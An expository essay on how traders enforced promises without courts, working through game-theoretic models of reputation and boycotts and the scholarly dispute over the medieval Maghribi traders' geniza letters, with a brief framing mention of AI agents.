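# How traders have kept promises without courts, and whether AI agents could do the same

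## Why a promise needs enforcing, and what can replace a court

Under private ordering, the parties to a trade make and enforce their own rules without the coercive power of the state. Medieval merchants, stockbrokers, diamond dealers and cattle ranchers have all done this, some where courts were weak or distant and others where good courts were available. The usual sanction is lost business, because a person who cheats one member of a group can no longer deal with the rest. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported that business people often settle disputes without reference to the contract or to legal sanctions. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, credits him with reviving research into enforcement outside the courts. The subject now also applies to AI agents, software that negotiates, buys, sells or works for someone with little supervision, because they may have to deal with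 parties whom no court can easily reach.

A merchant in eleventh-century Fustat (Old Cairo) with goods to sell in Palermo saves a great deal by consigning them to an overseas agent, a person who handles a distant merchant's goods. The merchant is then the principal, the person on whose behalf the overseas agent acts. But the merchant has to send his goods first, and the overseas agent can then sell them, report a lower price than he received, and keep the difference. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) uses this example to introduce the problem. A merchant who expects to be cheated keeps his goods at home, and a trade that would have benefited both men never happens.

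The same trouble can arise whenever goods and payment do not change hands at the same time. Thomas Hobbes described it in 1651: "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". His remedy was a common power strong enough to make both sides perform. Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, quotes the passage and adds that both sides may be tempted to cheat at once. A Sicilian cattle rancher told the sociologist Diego Gambetta that when the butcher came to buy an animal, each man knew the other wanted to cheat him, the rancher by supplying a poor animal and the butcher by not paying. So both paid a commission to a mafioso named Peppe.

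A paid third party such as Peppe can replace a court, but he also needs a reason to stay honest. In Dixit's analysis, his fee must be high enough that he would rather keep collecting it than betray a client. Conscience is another substitute, and societies put some effort into instilling it. Two firms that distrust each other can also merge, which turns the problem between them into one of internal management. In most of the well-known historical cases, however, the main substitute is the prospect of further trade.

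### The condition for honesty

A trader who cheats gains once, now, but loses some later dealings. If he cares only about his own profit, he will keep his promise as long as that gain is no more than what the lost dealings would be worth to him today.

Economists add up gains from dealings at different dates using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of a gain one period later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 now, and a gain of 1 the period after that is worth 0.81. The factor reflects more than impatience. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) sets it close to 1 where trade is frequent and close to 0 where people trade once or hardly ever. A trader who may well be bankrupt or dead by next year also has reason to discount next year's profits heavily.

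Write g for what the trader gains by cheating once, over and above what honest dealing would have brought him, v for the value per period of the dealings he would lose, and δ for the discount factor. If the losses start next period and go on for good, he stays honest when

g ≤ v × δ / (1 − δ)

The fraction is the sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … . At a discount factor of 0.9 it equals 9, so losing 1 in every future period is as bad as losing 9 today.

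Suppose each period's trade is worth 2 to the overseas agent in Palermo, cheating once would gain him 10, and his discount factor is 0.9. He works for several merchants, and each future deal has a one in five chance of being with the merchant he might cheat. If only that merchant stops hiring him, he loses an average of 0.4 per period, or 3.6 in total after discounting, so he cheats. If every merchant refuses to hire him from the next period on, he loses the full 2 per period, or 18 in total, and cheating no longer pays.

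Punishment is bilateral when only the victim stops dealing with a cheat, and collective, or in much of the literature "multilateral", when every member of the group does. Community enforcement is the wider term for keeping members honest through sanctions from people the cheat did not harm. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) analysed it in general terms for populations whose members keep changing partners.

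If only the victim would boycott him, the overseas agent in this example needs a discount factor above about 0.96 to stay honest. A general boycott lowers that threshold to about 0.83. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a partial boycott deters him if it covers about 56% of his future trade. Two firms that do most of their business with each other therefore don't need other traders to join a boycott, because the victim's own boycott covers enough of the cheater's trade.

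The figure of 18 is the overseas agent's exit cost, which is what a member loses if he leaves the group or is expelled. This assumes that he has nowhere else to go. If he could earn 1 per period working for outsiders, he would lose only 9 by being expelled, and he would cheat however united the merchants were. So a group's power over its members depends partly on how much better off they are inside it than outside. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992), a study of the diamond trade, gives a modern example. A dealer without access to the trading clubs can still buy stones on the open market, but he is at a disadvantage because the clubs are essential links in the worldwide distribution of diamonds.

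A cheat can also escape punishment by coming back under a new name. Collective punishment therefore needs a persistent identity, meaning a name or record that a cheat cannot cheaply replace. If the overseas agent could resume business under a new name at a cost of 4, a boycott of his old name would cost him at most 4, even if every merchant in the Mediterranean joined it. Online marketplaces have the same problem. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, notes that a trader who can quit a platform and rejoin under another name can never end up worse off than a newcomer. One remedy is to make newcomers trade on poor terms until they have established themselves. A cheat then loses more by starting again, but honest newcomers have to accept the same poor terms.

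### What the threat of a boycott requires

The sum of 18 applies only if the other merchants boycott the cheat. They will do that only if they hear about the cheating, agree that it was cheating, and find it worthwhile to punish.

Milgrom and colleagues see the main difficulty as keeping traders informed about each other's conduct. Two traders who rarely meet may still be honest with each other if each trades often within the community and the community knows how its members have behaved. Producing and sharing that information costs money, and the cost rises as the group grows. The information must also identify the cheater. Dixit points out that knowing only that somebody cheated is of little use, since punishing everyone may not deter the person who did it.

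Merchants can find it hard to agree on whether someone cheated, because little of what they call cheating is plain theft. Dixit uses the word to cover failing to take proper care and failing to keep to the spirit of a contract, and he cites work arguing that breaches of the spirit are often the real problem. An overseas agent who sends back a disappointing sum may have stolen some of it, sold too hastily, or met a bad market. If half the merchants in the example blame bad luck, the boycott covers half his trade and costs him 9, which is less than the 10 he gained. A community therefore needs a common standard of proper conduct, and often somebody to apply it to the facts.

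Then there is the cost of punishing. A merchant who refuses to hire a capable overseas agent on account of someone else's loss may be giving up a profit, and he would rather the others did it. One answer is to punish those who do not punish. Dixit calls this "second-round enforcement" and doubts that it works as well in practice as on paper. His example is Princeton University's honour code, which obliges students to report cheating in examinations and treats failure to report as a violation in itself; in surveys, over 60 per cent of respondents said they would not turn in a friend. Another answer is that punishing may pay. In the simplest model that Milgrom and colleagues consider, the next honest merchant who meets a cheat punishes him by cheating him in turn, which is profitable in itself. (Avner Greif, an economic historian, has a different argument to the same effect, that a known cheat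 is dearer to keep honest and so a worse person to hire.)

Even the victim may prefer to keep quiet. Ali and Miller's *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016) shows why with a model of three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, each in a continuing partnership with each of the others. Outsiders learn about a partnership only from what the partners tell them, and partners can leave things out but cannot invent them. Whenever two partners meet, each chooses how much effort to make. If both make effort a, each gains a. If one shirks while the other makes that effort, the shirker gains a + a². The extra gain from shirking, a², grows faster than the gain from working together.

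If Ann has only Bob's retaliation to fear, the most effort the pair can sustain is λ/r, where λ is the rate at which partners meet and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If Carol would also punish Ann, and everyone had to share everything they knew, the sustainable effort would double. But suppose Bob can choose what to tell. If he reports Ann, and he and Carol then shun her permanently, they have only each other left to lose, and their own partnership drops back to the lower level of effort. If he says nothing, Carol keeps working at the higher level, and he can shirk while she does. Bob tells the truth only if the effort expected is no higher than each pair could sustain alone. Ali and Miller prove that in any group of three or more, permanent ostracism does no better than bilateral punishment when communication is voluntary.

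Forgiveness helps keep Bob honest, because if Ann will eventually return to good standing, he can look forward to her cooperation and would delay it by cheating. Ali and Miller find that temporary ostracism can work better than permanent ostracism when the members are patient enough or the group is large enough. A temporary boycott would also be enough to deter the overseas agent in Palermo. In a general boycott of eight periods, he would lose about 10.25, just more than he gained by cheating.

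This result matters less where dealings are public, because others can see what Ann did even if Bob stays silent. But a public record only partly solves the problem if victims have to write it. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and Wolitzky reports strong evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly. This gave cheated buyers a reason not to leave bad ratings. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

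### Four explanations

Scholars who have studied particular groups disagree about what met these requirements, and especially about how large a role the state played. Richman complains that the literature has conflated two different practices. Some parties settle privately because both know roughly what a court would order. Ordinary commercial arbitration also depends on courts, since a court will enforce the agreement to arbitrate. Other parties rely on shunning, disdain or violence in place of the state's coercion. Only this second practice is private ordering in the strict sense, and it can be hard to tell in practice which one a group is using.

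Some scholars argue that reputation within a group is enough to make traders keep their promises. Greif argued this about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands of the western Mediterranean. In his account, they formed a coalition, a group whose members hire only one another and never hire a member who has cheated another. Greif (2012) defends the argument against its critics in *The Maghribi traders*, and the economist Edward Stringham has taken a similar view of the early stock markets of Amsterdam and London.

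The chief critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, argue from the merchants' letters that the Maghribi traders registered and enforced their contracts through Jewish and Muslim courts and did business with outsiders. In their view, informal pressure probably supplemented the courts.

Milgrom and colleagues, who write about the medieval fairs of Champagne, and Bernstein, who writes about diamond dealers, say that traders keep their promises largely because of organised institutions with their own judges. The diamond dealers use private arbitration, in which judges whom the traders appoint decide disputes under the traders' own rules. The medieval judge also applied the merchants' own code, but he might be a local official or a private merchant, and at the Champagne fairs the local lord could appoint him. Such judges make reputation effective where gossip alone would be too slow or too costly. A diamond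 dealer who takes a dispute to court without his club's permission risks a fine or expulsion.

The remaining position comes from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who first published his work on the cattle ranchers of Shasta County, California, in *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986). He found that the ranchers settled their disputes by norms of neighbourliness that overrode their formal legal rights. *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of his later book in Reason, reports that good neighbours almost never went to court, even under severe provocation. Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' welfare. In such groups, people deal with one another repeatedly, know each other's conduct and can each impose sanctions.

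## The case that reputation among medieval traders was enough

The Maghribi traders descended from Jewish merchants who left the Baghdad region in the tenth century, as it became politically insecure, and moved to Tunisia, then ruled by the Fatimid caliphs. When the caliphs moved their capital to Cairo, some of the traders followed. People in Egypt called them Maghribis, from the Arabic word for the Muslim West. Greif argues in *Private-Order Contract Enforcement Institutions*, a chapter of his 2006 book, that these traders kept their overseas agents honest through the threat of lost business. The chapter's central model first appeared in his *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993).

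The evidence comes from the geniza, or storeroom, of a synagogue in Fustat. The traders left every document in Hebrew script there for religious reasons. They wrote their business correspondence in Judeo-Arabic, an Arabic dialect in Hebrew script, so the storeroom held price lists and complaints about partners as well as religious texts. About a thousand of the papers concern eleventh-century trade in the Muslim Mediterranean, and Greif worked from about 250 of them.

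Most of the traders invested several hundred to several thousand dinars in merchandise. A middle-class family in Fustat spent two or three dinars a month, so three hundred dinars would have supported it for at least eight years. An overseas agent entrusted with such goods paid the customs and bribes, stored the goods, and decided when to sell them, to whom, and on what credit terms. Naharay ben Nissim, a prominent merchant in Fustat, used more than 90 such agents.

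Family members account for less than 12 per cent of the agency relations in Greif's sample, though merchants might be expected to give this kind of work to relatives. Allegations of misconduct appear in less than 5 per cent of the documents. This suggests that something kept overseas agents honest, but either good courts or a good system of reputation could have done so. The 5 per cent figure also depends on what counts as misconduct. Late payment of debts comes up often in the letters, but Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) sets it aside as a sign that traders were short of cash, which people at the time did not regard as cheating.

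Greif doubts that courts kept agents honest, because they could not find out what had happened. Months after a sale in a distant port, a judge in Fustat could not check what condition the goods had arrived in, what price they had fetched or how large a bribe had been paid at the harbour. Jewish law also limited what a merchant could sue for. An agent who bought goods worth 1 dinar and charged the merchant 100 was not liable. In 1095 an agent who had received 70 dinars reported that he had lost all but 20. The merchant was certain that the agent had cheated him but had no legal claim. Some agents disappeared. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* mentions two brokers, a father and son, who vanished from Fustat in the early twelfth century with about 200 dinars' worth of other people's goods.

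The traders did use courts. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif says that Jewish and Muslim courts registered agreements, helped parties to compromise, dealt with debts and accounts, and made misconduct public. But he claims that fear of a court was not what kept an overseas agent honest once he held someone else's goods.

### What the traders wrote to each other

In the first decade of the eleventh century Samhun ben Da'ud, a prominent trader in Tunisia, wrote an aggrieved letter to Joseph ben 'Awkal in Fustat. The two men handled goods for each other. Joseph had told Samhun, "If your handling of my business is correct, then I shall send you goods." He then came to believe that Samhun was late in sending his revenues, and retaliated by ignoring Samhun's request to pay two of Samhun's creditors in Fustat, without telling the creditors about the request. By the time Samhun found out, their letters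 of condemnation "had reached everyone", and he complained that his reputation was being ruined.

The letter is good evidence that a merchant made future business depend on past conduct, and that bad news travelled from Egypt to Tunisia. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the news went no further than two cities, relying on a translation in which the letters reached everyone "here". Greif replies that two other translations have only "everyone", and that the two cities were the traders' most important centres anyway. But the condemnation came from unpaid creditors. Nothing in the episode shows that merchants who had never dealt with Samhun refused to hire him.

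Samhun also gave two reasons for working for Joseph. The first was a share of the profits. He had sold Joseph's pearls for twice their cost, and he asked whether he should not have taken a quarter of the gain. The second was that he wanted to benefit from Joseph's high standing in Fustat when he sent his own goods there. Greif infers that an overseas agent who lost his reputation lost both his earnings from other people's goods and part of the return on his own.

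A letter of 1059 from Mazara in Sicily describes a promise kept by buyers rather than overseas agents. The writer had illegally sold flax in Sfax, on the Tunisian coast, before the ships arrived and the trading season officially opened, at an average price of 13 dinars a load. When the ships came in, the price fell to 8, and the buyers refused to pay what they had promised. They eventually paid, and the seller credited their concern for their honour, without which he said he would have received nothing. The buyers gave up 5 dinars a load to keep a contract that the seller could presumably not have taken to a judge.

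The case of Khalluf ben Musa, a pepper seller in Palermo, is more puzzling. He held two loads of pepper, one his own and one belonging to Yeshu'a ben Isma'il in Alexandria. Prices were low, so he waited. As the ships prepared to leave, the slump got worse, and Khalluf, "afraid that suspicion might arise" against him, sold Yeshu'a's load to Spanish merchants for 133 quarter-dinars. The night before the ships sailed, new buyers arrived and he sold his own load for 140 to 142. He then put both sales into the partnership, so Yeshu'a shared in the better price.

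According to *The Maghribi traders*, Khalluf had no legal obligation to do this. He was not trying to keep Yeshu'a's business either, because in the same letter he asked Yeshu'a to settle the account and give the balance to Khalluf's brother-in-law. Greif concludes that Khalluf was protecting his reputation with the other traders. An honest man who cared nothing for his reputation might have done the same, and Khalluf had reason to describe his own conduct favourably. Still, he wrote that he feared suspicion, and a man ending his dealings with a partner has less to fear from that partner's suspicion than from other people's.

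These letters show traders giving up money to protect their reputations, but they do not show a boycott by merchants who had lost nothing themselves. Greif's clearest example of such a boycott is the case of Abun ben Zedaka of Jerusalem, whom other traders shunned over an accusation of embezzlement, but Greif's critics read the documents differently.

### How the traders defined cheating

A boycott needs a common standard of conduct. A detailed contract could have supplied one, but letters were too slow for a merchant and an agent to negotiate a contract before each shipment, or for the agent to wait for new orders whenever something unexpected happened. So merchants sent instructions and let their agents decide the rest. Musa ben Ya'qub wrote from Tyre to his partner in Fustat, "Do whatever your propitious judgment suggests to you."

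Such freedom would have made cheating easy and hard to prove. Greif argues that traders dealt with this through a shared "merchants' law", a set of customary rules about what a proper agent did when his instructions didn't cover a situation. These rules served as a default contract. His main evidence is a letter of about 1050 to Naharay ben Nissim, who had fallen out with his agent in Palermo. Maymun ben Khalfa, another trader there, sided with the agent. He told Naharay that the man had done what the trade required, and that what Naharay wanted was against the merchants' law.

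The phrase can also mean "the way of the trade", which sounds much less like a code. Greif concedes that little is known about what the rules contained or how they changed. The best evidence that they existed comes from outside the traders' letters. In the twelfth century the Jewish scholar Maimonides, who lived in Fustat, wrote in his legal code that a partner who had agreed no specific terms should follow the local custom for the goods involved. Early Islamic legal writers also often deferred to merchants' custom. If Maimonides was describing the same customs, they were not unique to the Maghribis, and judges could have applied them too.

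A drawback of the merchants' law was that an agent whose livelihood depended on his reputation among other traders would choose the action that looked correct over the most profitable one. For example, Joseph ben Yeshu'a, an eleventh-century agent, told a merchant that he could not act without written instructions, because he did not want people to say he had done something without orders.

### Why shun a man who has cheated someone else?

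Even when everyone agrees that an agent cheated, a merchant in another port who lost nothing may still want to hire him. Greif looks for a reason to shun the cheat that would hold even if all agents were equally tempted. He does not rely on the idea that cheating once shows a man to be dishonest, partly because he finds no sign in the letters that traders reasoned this way. He also cites Maymun, who thought Naharay's agent was innocent yet wrote that the quarrel bothered all of them. Greif infers that an open accusation would have forced Maymun to stop using the agent, whatever he thought of the man's character.

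In his model, each merchant can employ one overseas agent per period. An honest agent earns a wage W, and one who cheats takes α instead. In each period, the merchant has to part with even an honest agent with probability τ, for example because trade has moved to another port. An agent without a merchant earns w̄ elsewhere. His chance of being rehired next period is h_h if he has always been honest and h_c if he has cheated. There are more agents than merchants, and everybody learns who has cheated.

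The agents in the model also live forever. This is somewhat realistic because an old trader's reputation still mattered to his family. Traders' sons became traders and supported their parents in old age, and public opinion held relatives responsible for each other's dealings.

Let V be the value today of having a merchant and remaining honest, and let U be the value of having none, counting income from the next period on. As before, δ is the discount factor. Then

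V = W + δ(1 − τ)V + τU_h

U_i = δ[h_i V + (1 − h_i)(w̄ + U_i)]

where i stands for h (an honest agent) or c (a cheat). The first equation adds this period's wage to the value of keeping the position and the value of losing it through no fault of his own. In the second, the agent either finds a new merchant next period or earns w̄ and goes on looking. He stays honest if

V ≥ α + U_c

that is, if his position is worth at least as much as the proceeds of cheating plus life as a known cheat.

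Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the chance of forced separation in each period is one in two, an agent gains 10 by cheating, outside pay is 1, and there are two overseas agents for every merchant. Half the merchants then need a new agent each period. For every two merchants there are four agents. One is still employed and the other three are looking for the one open job, so an honest agent's chance of being rehired is 1/3.

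Under collective punishment nobody rehires a cheat, so h_c is 0. He earns 1 in every future period, which is worth 9 today. An honest position must therefore be worth at least 10 + 9 = 19. Putting 19 into the second equation makes an honest agent's time out of work worth 15.75, and the first equation then gives the lowest wage that keeps him honest:

W = 19 − 0.45 × 19 − 0.5 × 15.75 ≈ 2.6

Under bilateral punishment, a cheat has the same 1/3 chance of a new position as anyone else, so he loses much less by being dismissed. To deter him, the position has to be so good that even a spell out of work is a serious loss. The position is then worth 46 to him, being out of work is worth 36, and the lowest wage that keeps him honest is 7.3.

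These figures come from discounting once per period, as *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) does in restating the model. The annex to Greif's chapter discounts an agent's later prospects a second time if he fails to find work, which gives about 2.6 and 6.6.

The gap between the two wages can decide whether a merchant hires an agent at all. Say a merchant earns 10 by travelling with his own goods and 15 by using an overseas agent, before paying the agent. He can afford a wage of up to 5. If all the merchants would boycott a cheat, a wage of 2.6 is enough to keep the agent honest, so the merchant hires him and both men gain. If only the victim would, the merchant would have to pay 7.3, so he travels with his goods himself.

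Now let a known cheat offer this merchant his services. The merchant bears him no grudge and thinks him no worse than other men. But when this job ends, as it has an even chance of doing each period, an honest agent goes back to a market that will hire him and the cheat goes back to earning 1. The cheat's good behaviour therefore buys him less. Putting 9 in place of 15.75 in the calculation above gives the wage that would keep him honest:

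W = 19 − 0.45 × 19 − 0.5 × 9 ≈ 6.0

The merchant can hire an honest man for 2.6, so he turns the cheat away out of self-interest. No one has to threaten to punish him for breaking the boycott, so there is no need to make bystanders punish at their own expense.

The argument depends on the chance of forced separation. If positions ended only through cheating, the lowest wage that would keep an agent honest would be 1.9 for honest men and cheats alike, and merchants would have no reason to prefer either. Greif accepts that a boycott based on that indifference would be precarious.

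Greif's reasoning is also deliberately circular. A cheat costs more to hire because other merchants will not hire him, and they will not hire him because he costs more. If merchants expected only the victim to punish a cheat, he would have the same prospects as anyone else and no reason to charge more, so other merchants would have no reason to avoid him. Either set of expectations sustains itself once merchants hold it. Greif therefore cannot use the model to predict which set a group will have, and in *The Maghribi traders* he turns to culture, contrasting the Maghribis with the more individualist merchants of Genoa.

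By the same arithmetic, Maghribi merchants hire within the group. An outsider does not expect another Maghribi to employ him afterwards, so he has as little to lose by cheating as someone who has already cheated. If his outside pay is also the same, he must be paid the same 6.0 to stay honest. The coalition therefore needs no rule against hiring outsiders, as long as its members expect each other not to hire them.

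Greif uses this to explain why the Maghribis did not hire Jewish traders from Italy, even though they shared a religion and the Maghribis thought trade with Italy very profitable. S. D. Goitein, the historian who published many of the letters, suspected that such dealings took place but left no trace in Fustat because the correspondence did not pass through Egypt. Greif answers that Sicily lay on the route to Italy and that the geniza contains many letters about agents in Sicily. He also notes that only two of the 97 traders named in the papers of Naharay ben Nissim were Muslims.

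Some of the traders' routines also fit this explanation. They kept a separate account for each venture, which made it easier to check an agent's report against what others said about prices that season. They rarely committed to an agent for long, so a merchant who became suspicious could soon leave. Agents did important business in front of other members and named the witnesses in their reports. A merchant who relied on courts might also have wanted separate accounts and witnesses, so these habits are weaker evidence than the pattern of hiring.

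### Whether the victim would dismiss the cheat

The argument so far explains why other merchants avoid an agent who has cheated, but Harbord asks why the victim would dismiss him. Finding a new agent costs something, and nothing in the model suggests that the new one would be any better. If nobody else knows about the theft, the old agent still has his good name to protect and will be honest next time for the same wage. The victim therefore does best to say nothing and keep him. Agents can foresee this, so they all cheat, and merchants stop hiring them.

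Greif's model avoids this by assuming that everyone sees every act of cheating. A victim who kept employing a cheat would then have to pay him the higher wage, because everyone else would shun him. Harbord doubts that the traders knew so much about each other's affairs. In one letter, an agent told his correspondent the real owner of a consignment and added that "no one knows this except myself". In another, a trader in a lawsuit before the rabbinical court of Fustat wrote that his opponent's stubbornness was forcing him to tell Jewish communities in east and west what the man had done, implying that they did not already know.

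Harbord's solution relies on a practice that Greif reports but leaves out of his model. The traders shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. One merchant wrote that he had released his agent from a dispute for 100 dinars and asked his correspondent to take note of it. Harbord reads this as a sign that others could deal with the agent again.

With the numbers used above, a cheat who has taken 10 would pay up to about 7.4 at once to avoid being shunned for ever. That leaves him with 2.6, the wage he would have earned honestly, so he gains nothing by cheating. If he refuses to pay, the victim has a reason to dismiss him and spread the word, because a man nobody will hire will soon offer compensation so that he can work again. The lowest wage that keeps him honest is still 2.6, and the victim no longer has to act against his own interest.

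Compensation, however, gives a merchant a reason to accuse an honest agent, since he could collect 7.4 for a theft that never happened. One of the traders' rules may have discouraged this. If a trader stood accused of cheating, others could cheat him without being boycotted. Harbord assumes that a merchant caught making a false accusation loses one period's profit this way. If the merchant makes 15 before wages, lying doesn't pay if the chance of being caught is at least 40 per cent. On this view, the witnesses whom agents named in their reports protected the agents as much as the merchants.

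Harbord then allows for honest losses. Ships sank and pirates took cargoes, and an agent could not always prove it. Forgiving every unproved loss would encourage agents to invent them, so merchants have to punish unlucky agents as well as dishonest ones. If the penalty is permanent exclusion and one consignment in twenty is lost without proof, an honest agent who handles one consignment a season has a 40 per cent chance of expulsion within ten seasons. He will want a higher wage for that risk. Unless new members replace those expelled, the group eventually runs out of people to hire.

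Under compensation, the unlucky agent pays and keeps working. Harbord shows that merchants would also entrust larger consignments to their agents under this arrangement, if the gain from theft keeps rising with consignment size while the gain from trade levels off. One of the letters concerns a merchant who had stopped working with an agent because a cargo of brazilwood went astray and the merchant was not compensated. Like the temporary ostracism that Ali and Miller study, compensation lets a person who has lost his good standing regain it.

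Harbord's other objection is that the Maghribis did not much resemble employers and employees. Goitein found almost no agents who received wages or commissions. Most traders were both merchants and overseas agents, and many worked through "formal friendships", in which two men in different ports looked after each other's goods without pay. So in Harbord's second model every trader is both merchant and agent, and the lowest wage that keeps him honest can be zero. Suppose each trader has a friend abroad and gains 5 per period from the arrangement compared with trading alone. A trader who steals his friend's goods gains 10 once but loses 5 in every later period, a loss worth 45 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Because the loss exceeds the gain, he stays honest without pay, as he would at any discount factor above two-thirds.

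In this version the victim has his own reason to break off the friendship. Once a man has cheated, his friend may cheat him back without penalty. The cheat expects this and will cheat again, so neither can gain by continuing the friendship. The victim no longer needs compensation to make him act, but without it every honest trader would eventually be expelled over losses at sea that he couldn't prove.

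## The case that the same traders relied on law

Edwards and Ogilvie concluded in 2008, from the same letters, that the Maghribi traders enforced their contracts mainly through the legal system. They accepted that a trader's reputation mattered to him, but denied that the coalition existed. In their view, none of Greif's examples showed the whole body of traders punishing a cheat.

The traders had several courts to choose from. In the Muslim Mediterranean, people lived under the law of their own religion wherever they went. A Maghribi trader therefore turned first to the Jewish courts, which served the whole Jewish community. He could also go to a qadi, a Muslim judge, and traders sometimes recorded the same transaction with both a Jewish court and a qadi. If a Jewish debtor would not pay, Jewish officials claimed the right to hand him over to the Muslim authorities. One large debt case went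 to the sultan.

The traders also formed partnerships by legal contract, which set out what each man invested, how they would share profits and losses, and when they would exchange accounts. Goitein thought that overseas trade relied mostly on informal cooperation between business friends, but that such friends usually had one or more partnerships too. Edwards and Ogilvie infer that a friendship might last a lifetime while the separate ventures within it had a legal basis. Traders also took care over legal proof. Joseph ben Jacob ben Yahboy of Qayrawan, in Tunisia, certified all his dead partner's letters in court and prepared three copies to support a claim that the partner had owed him money.

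The Maghribis' dealings with outsiders are another difficulty for Greif. They regularly gave overland shipments to Muslim business friends, who could travel on the Jewish Sabbath. A trader in Mazara wrote about a stock of oil that he owned jointly with "some Muslims and Jews, people of Sicily". If only the fear of exclusion from the group kept overseas agents honest, Maghribis could not have trusted anyone outside it.

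Greif replies that outsiders cost more to keep honest in his model, so it predicts few of them rather than none. In *The Maghribi traders* he reviews the documents that Edwards and Ogilvie cite and finds six Muslim partners and agents, or at most ten, among at least 550. In Genoa, by contrast, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the money that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The comparison is uneven because the Genoese figure covers everyone who was not Genoese, while the Maghribi figure covers only Muslims and leaves out Jews from other groups.

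Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled fast enough for a boycott to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, answers that slow letters would have hampered courts at least as much. Besides, a merchant only needs to learn of an agent's thefts before hiring him, not as they happen.

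Some of the evidence for a coalition has other explanations. Maymun wrote that Naharay's quarrel with his agent in Palermo worried everyone, and Greif took this as fear of a boycott. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the agent was the merchants' official representative in the port, who arranged storage and payments for absent traders, so any doubt about his honesty affected all of them. Greif answers that Maymun called the agent only "our respectable elder". Khalluf, right after describing how he had shared the better price of his pepper, wrote, "I do not expect gratitude from men." Edwards and Ogilvie think he shared it because he wanted to end a difficult partnership without complications.

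### How the critics' claim changed

On his web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif quotes three versions of his critics' argument. In 2008 they called the legal system "the main contract-enforcement mechanism". In 2009 they wrote that the traders used it alongside reputation and repeated dealings between the same parties. By 2012 they held that "no sensible conclusions can be drawn" about the law's importance relative to other methods, though traders did use it "as a last resort".

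Greif chose these quotations as a party to the dispute, but Edwards and Ogilvie also concede in the abstract of their 2012 article that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. They still maintain that no example shows a coalition. This later position is easier to defend, and part of it was already in the 2008 paper, which described the cases of Abun and Samhun as falling between punishment by the victim alone and punishment by the whole group, and said that merchants in most economies use gossip in this way.

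### Abun ben Zedaka

On 17 March 1055 Abun ben Zedaka wrote from Jerusalem to Hayyim ben Ammar, a merchant whose family came from Palermo. Abun complained that whatever people were discussing, somebody would claim that he had "consumed the money of the Maghribi elder". When he greeted people, they replied that he owed money to the authorities. One person would put the sum at 100 dinars and another at 500, and lately everyone was saying 1,000.

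In Greif's original account, people accused Abun of embezzling another Maghribi trader's money but did not charge him in court, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute almost every part of this.

They argue that the victim may not have been a trader at all. The letter calls him a *sheikh*, which can mean any gentleman or elder. Greif points out that Abun used the same word in this letter for two men known to be traders. Moshe Gil, who published the letters, also supports Greif's reading, identifying the money as the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem. But Greif adds in a footnote to *The Maghribi traders* that the dead man was Hayyim's father. If so, Abun was writing to the victim's son, and Hayyim's coldness towards Abun is not evidence of how merchants with no stake in the affair behaved. The quarrel was also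 at least partly about an inheritance, which courts routinely handled.

The argument about a legal charge depends on one word. Abun cursed whoever had written to Hayyim based on what he had heard "in the court of the Head", meaning the head of the yeshiva, the leading Jewish authority in Jerusalem. Edwards and Ogilvie took this to be a court of law and concluded that someone had charged Abun there. In 2012 Greif replied that the word in the letter is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, such as a courtyard, a reception hall or a synagogue. Gil had copied the word correctly but mistranslated it as *beit-din*, the Hebrew for a court of law.

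However, judges could also sit in a *majlis*. In 2008 Greif himself described the court of the Head as both a court of law and a place of higher learning. He wrote that we cannot know whether Hayyim's informant had heard a rumour or a formal complaint there, and that Abun's opponents may also have approached a Muslim court. That summarises the evidence better than either side's firmer statements, because the word *majlis* does not settle whether anyone charged Abun.

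Edwards and Ogilvie found only one merchant who had cut ties with Abun. This was Naharay ben Nissim in Fustat, who had stopped answering Abun's letters. Greif counts three: Naharay, Hayyim, and Khalaf ben Salama, who had not replied to Abun or his brother-in-law. Edwards and Ogilvie said they were quoting the letter in full, but they omitted a part that mentions Khalaf.

The two sides also translate the passage about Naharay differently. In Greif's version, Abun excuses Naharay because Naharay does not want to risk "the public exposure of an answer". In the version Edwards and Ogilvie use, Naharay fears "censure in my response". Greif's reading suggests that other traders were watching who wrote to Abun. Letters between traders were a public matter, he explains, and writing to a man announced a willingness to do business with him.

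If Hayyim was the victim's son, that leaves two named merchants who avoided Abun over somebody else's money, and neither was clearly in Sicily. In 2008, Greif placed Hayyim in Palermo, based on other letters, while Edwards and Ogilvie placed him in Alexandria. By 2012, Greif was calling the distance a marginal matter.

The effects on Abun's business are also uncertain. Edwards and Ogilvie note that within four years he was trading with Naharay again, and they find nothing in his later letters about the compromise and compensation that, according to Greif, had ended the affair. But in one of those letters Abun complained that "in these lands there is no one who will partner up" with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded in her 2005 dissertation, which Greif quotes, that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping his associates or finding new ones. The case is therefore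 fair evidence that gossip could lose a trader the business of people he had not harmed, but poor evidence that all the Maghribis shunned him or that anyone did so permanently.

### Counting the documents

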